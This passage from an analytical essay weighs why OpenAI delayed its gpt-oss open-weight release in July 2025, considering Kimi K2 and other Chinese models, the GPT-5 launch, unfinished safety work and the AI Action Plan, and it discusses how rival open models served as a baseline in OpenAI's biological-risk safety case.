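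Willison (2025) gave the most careful version of the argument on 30 July. He listed the month's Chinese open-weight releases and wondered whether "part of the reason" for the delay was that OpenAI wanted its model to be notably better than all of them. But only K2 was out when Altman announced the delay, so the other releases could have prolonged it but can't have started it.

The coincidence of dates is also less striking than it seems. The finished list includes releases on eight of July's 23 weekdays, so a delay announced on a random weekday that month had about a 35% chance of coinciding with at least one. The chance is about 4% if only K2 counts. K2's unusual strength is a reason to single it out, but observers would probably have connected the delay to almost any good Chinese release that day.

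If K2 was the cause, OpenAI had at most about a day to notice the model, judge it superior and postpone the launch. That is possible, since postponing takes only a decision and a post on X. OpenAI may also have heard about K2 beforehand, as it heard about Stability's plans in 2022. But K2 was not a close competitor to gpt-oss, because it has a trillion weights, more than eight times as many as the larger gpt-oss model, and needs far more hardware.

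Closer competitors to gpt-oss came out later in July. The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-4.5 Air, with 106 billion weights, on 28 July, and Alibaba published a reasoning model with 30 billion on 30 July. Willison could run models of both sizes on his laptop. If OpenAI had been determined to beat every comparable Chinese model, it would have had more reason to wait at the end of July than on 11 July, but it released gpt-oss within a week of Alibaba's model. It may have been confident that gpt-oss was better.

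In *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, Nathan Lambert of the Interconnects newsletter reported that someone at OpenAI had told him the K2 rumour was "very likely not true". This denial lowers the probability that the rumour was true only a little, because an employee would have had good reason to deny it even if it were true, and the hedge suggests that this one may not have taken part in the decision.

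### Launching before GPT-5

The GPT-5 launch explains the final date of gpt-oss better than it explains the July delay. Business Today (2025) reported on 25 July that OpenAI expected to launch the open model before the end of the month and GPT-5 in early August. gpt-oss missed that target by five days but still came out two days before GPT-5. This order made commercial sense because if gpt-oss had come out after GPT-5, reviewers would have compared the two, and the free model would have looked weaker.

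OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted all along to publish gpt-oss just before GPT-5, because it first planned the release for June and then for mid-July. It could have decided on 11 July to move the release closer to GPT-5, but then it would have had a date in mind, and Altman said he had none. It also seems unlikely that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to keep the planned week clear for ChatGPT agent, which it launched on 17 July, because it later launched gpt-oss and GPT-5 within three days of each other.

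ChatGPT agent fits the safety explanation better. OpenAI treated it as having high capability in biology under its own risk framework, and Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason for taking particular care over gpt-oss's biological capabilities. In the week before the planned release of gpt-oss, OpenAI was preparing to launch a closed product with special biological safeguards. It could add more safeguards to that product after launch, but couldn't add them to gpt-oss once people had downloaded the weights.

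**There is about a 75% chance that the July delay would not have happened without unfinished safety work**, and about a 10% chance that it would not have happened without K2. There is roughly an even chance that GPT-5 moved the final date by at least a few days. Dated checkpoints would do most to change these estimates, especially if they showed that OpenAI went back to general training after 11 July and the model's scores rose.

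### Rival models as a baseline for acceptable risk

Chinese models may have made the release easier to approve, even if they put no pressure on OpenAI to publish or delay it. OpenAI's safety case relied partly on the finding that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues explain that they emphasized the comparison with existing models more than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little after publishing the weights.

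A rival's model gives permission in this way by lowering the additional risk of a release that the company already wants to make. Pressure gives the company a reason to want the release, for example by threatening its sales or reputation. Dangerous open models, however many there were, would not have given OpenAI an interest in publishing weights if it had none.

The two can also conflict. If OpenAI was trying to outdo K2, it wanted gpt-oss to be clearly better, but its safety argument needed gpt-oss to be at most slightly better, at least in biology. A developer can partly satisfy both by removing hazardous material from the training data while improving the model in other subjects. However, Wallace and colleagues found little sign that OpenAI's filtering held back gpt-oss in biology, where it did about as well as one would expect from its general ability.

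During the delay, K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss. Until 11 July the main baseline was R1-0528, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average in SecureBio's tests, even when R1-0528 could browse the web. In OpenAI's follow-up comparisons, the two newer models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had published in mid-July as planned, it would have had to explain a small but fairly consistent lead over the best open model it had tested.

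The case still had weaknesses in August. On TroubleshootingBench, the test OpenAI added after the outside review, both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better than the open competitors. In other comparisons, OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and let it browse but did neither for the competitors, which probably made gpt-oss's lead look larger than it was.

The newer models, K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, were probably not essential to the approval, because OpenAI had planned to launch before either existed. It had also concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell below its threshold for high capability, and that finding might have been enough for approval. Suppose, for illustration, that the two models raised the chance of approval from 80% to 90%. By the formula for the probability of necessity, the chance that the approval depended on them is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.9, or about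 11%. Strong open models as a group, including R1 and its update, would matter more. If the chance of approval without any of them was 60%, the chance that the approval depended on them is 33%.

A release that needed this permission still counts as a competitive response, but release dates can't distinguish the permission from competitive pressure, because both make a developer more likely to publish after its rivals do. The minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests, might show whether the comparison with other open models affected the decision to release.

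gpt-oss also became part of the baseline on 5 August, so the next developer could cite it to justify a release, just as OpenAI had cited K2. To keep risk from building up this way, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging a release's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds to the baseline.

### Whether the Action Plan set the date

The White House's Action Plan came out 13 days before gpt-oss, so OpenAI could have waited for it or hurried to follow it.

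OpenAI first meant to release gpt-oss in June and then in the week of 14 July, both before the AI Action Plan came out, which is evidence that it wasn't waiting for the plan. It can't have been surprised by the plan's timing, because Trump's January order had given officials 180 days to produce it, ending on 22 July. OpenAI might still have decided on 11 July to launch alongside the plan, but then the obvious release date would have been 23 or 24 July, not 5 August, when the plan was no longer news.

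There is also no sign that OpenAI hurried the release because of the Action Plan. After the plan came out, OpenAI was testing Alibaba's new model, and it missed the end-of-July target that Business Today reported. The probability that the plan moved the release by more than a few days is below 5%.
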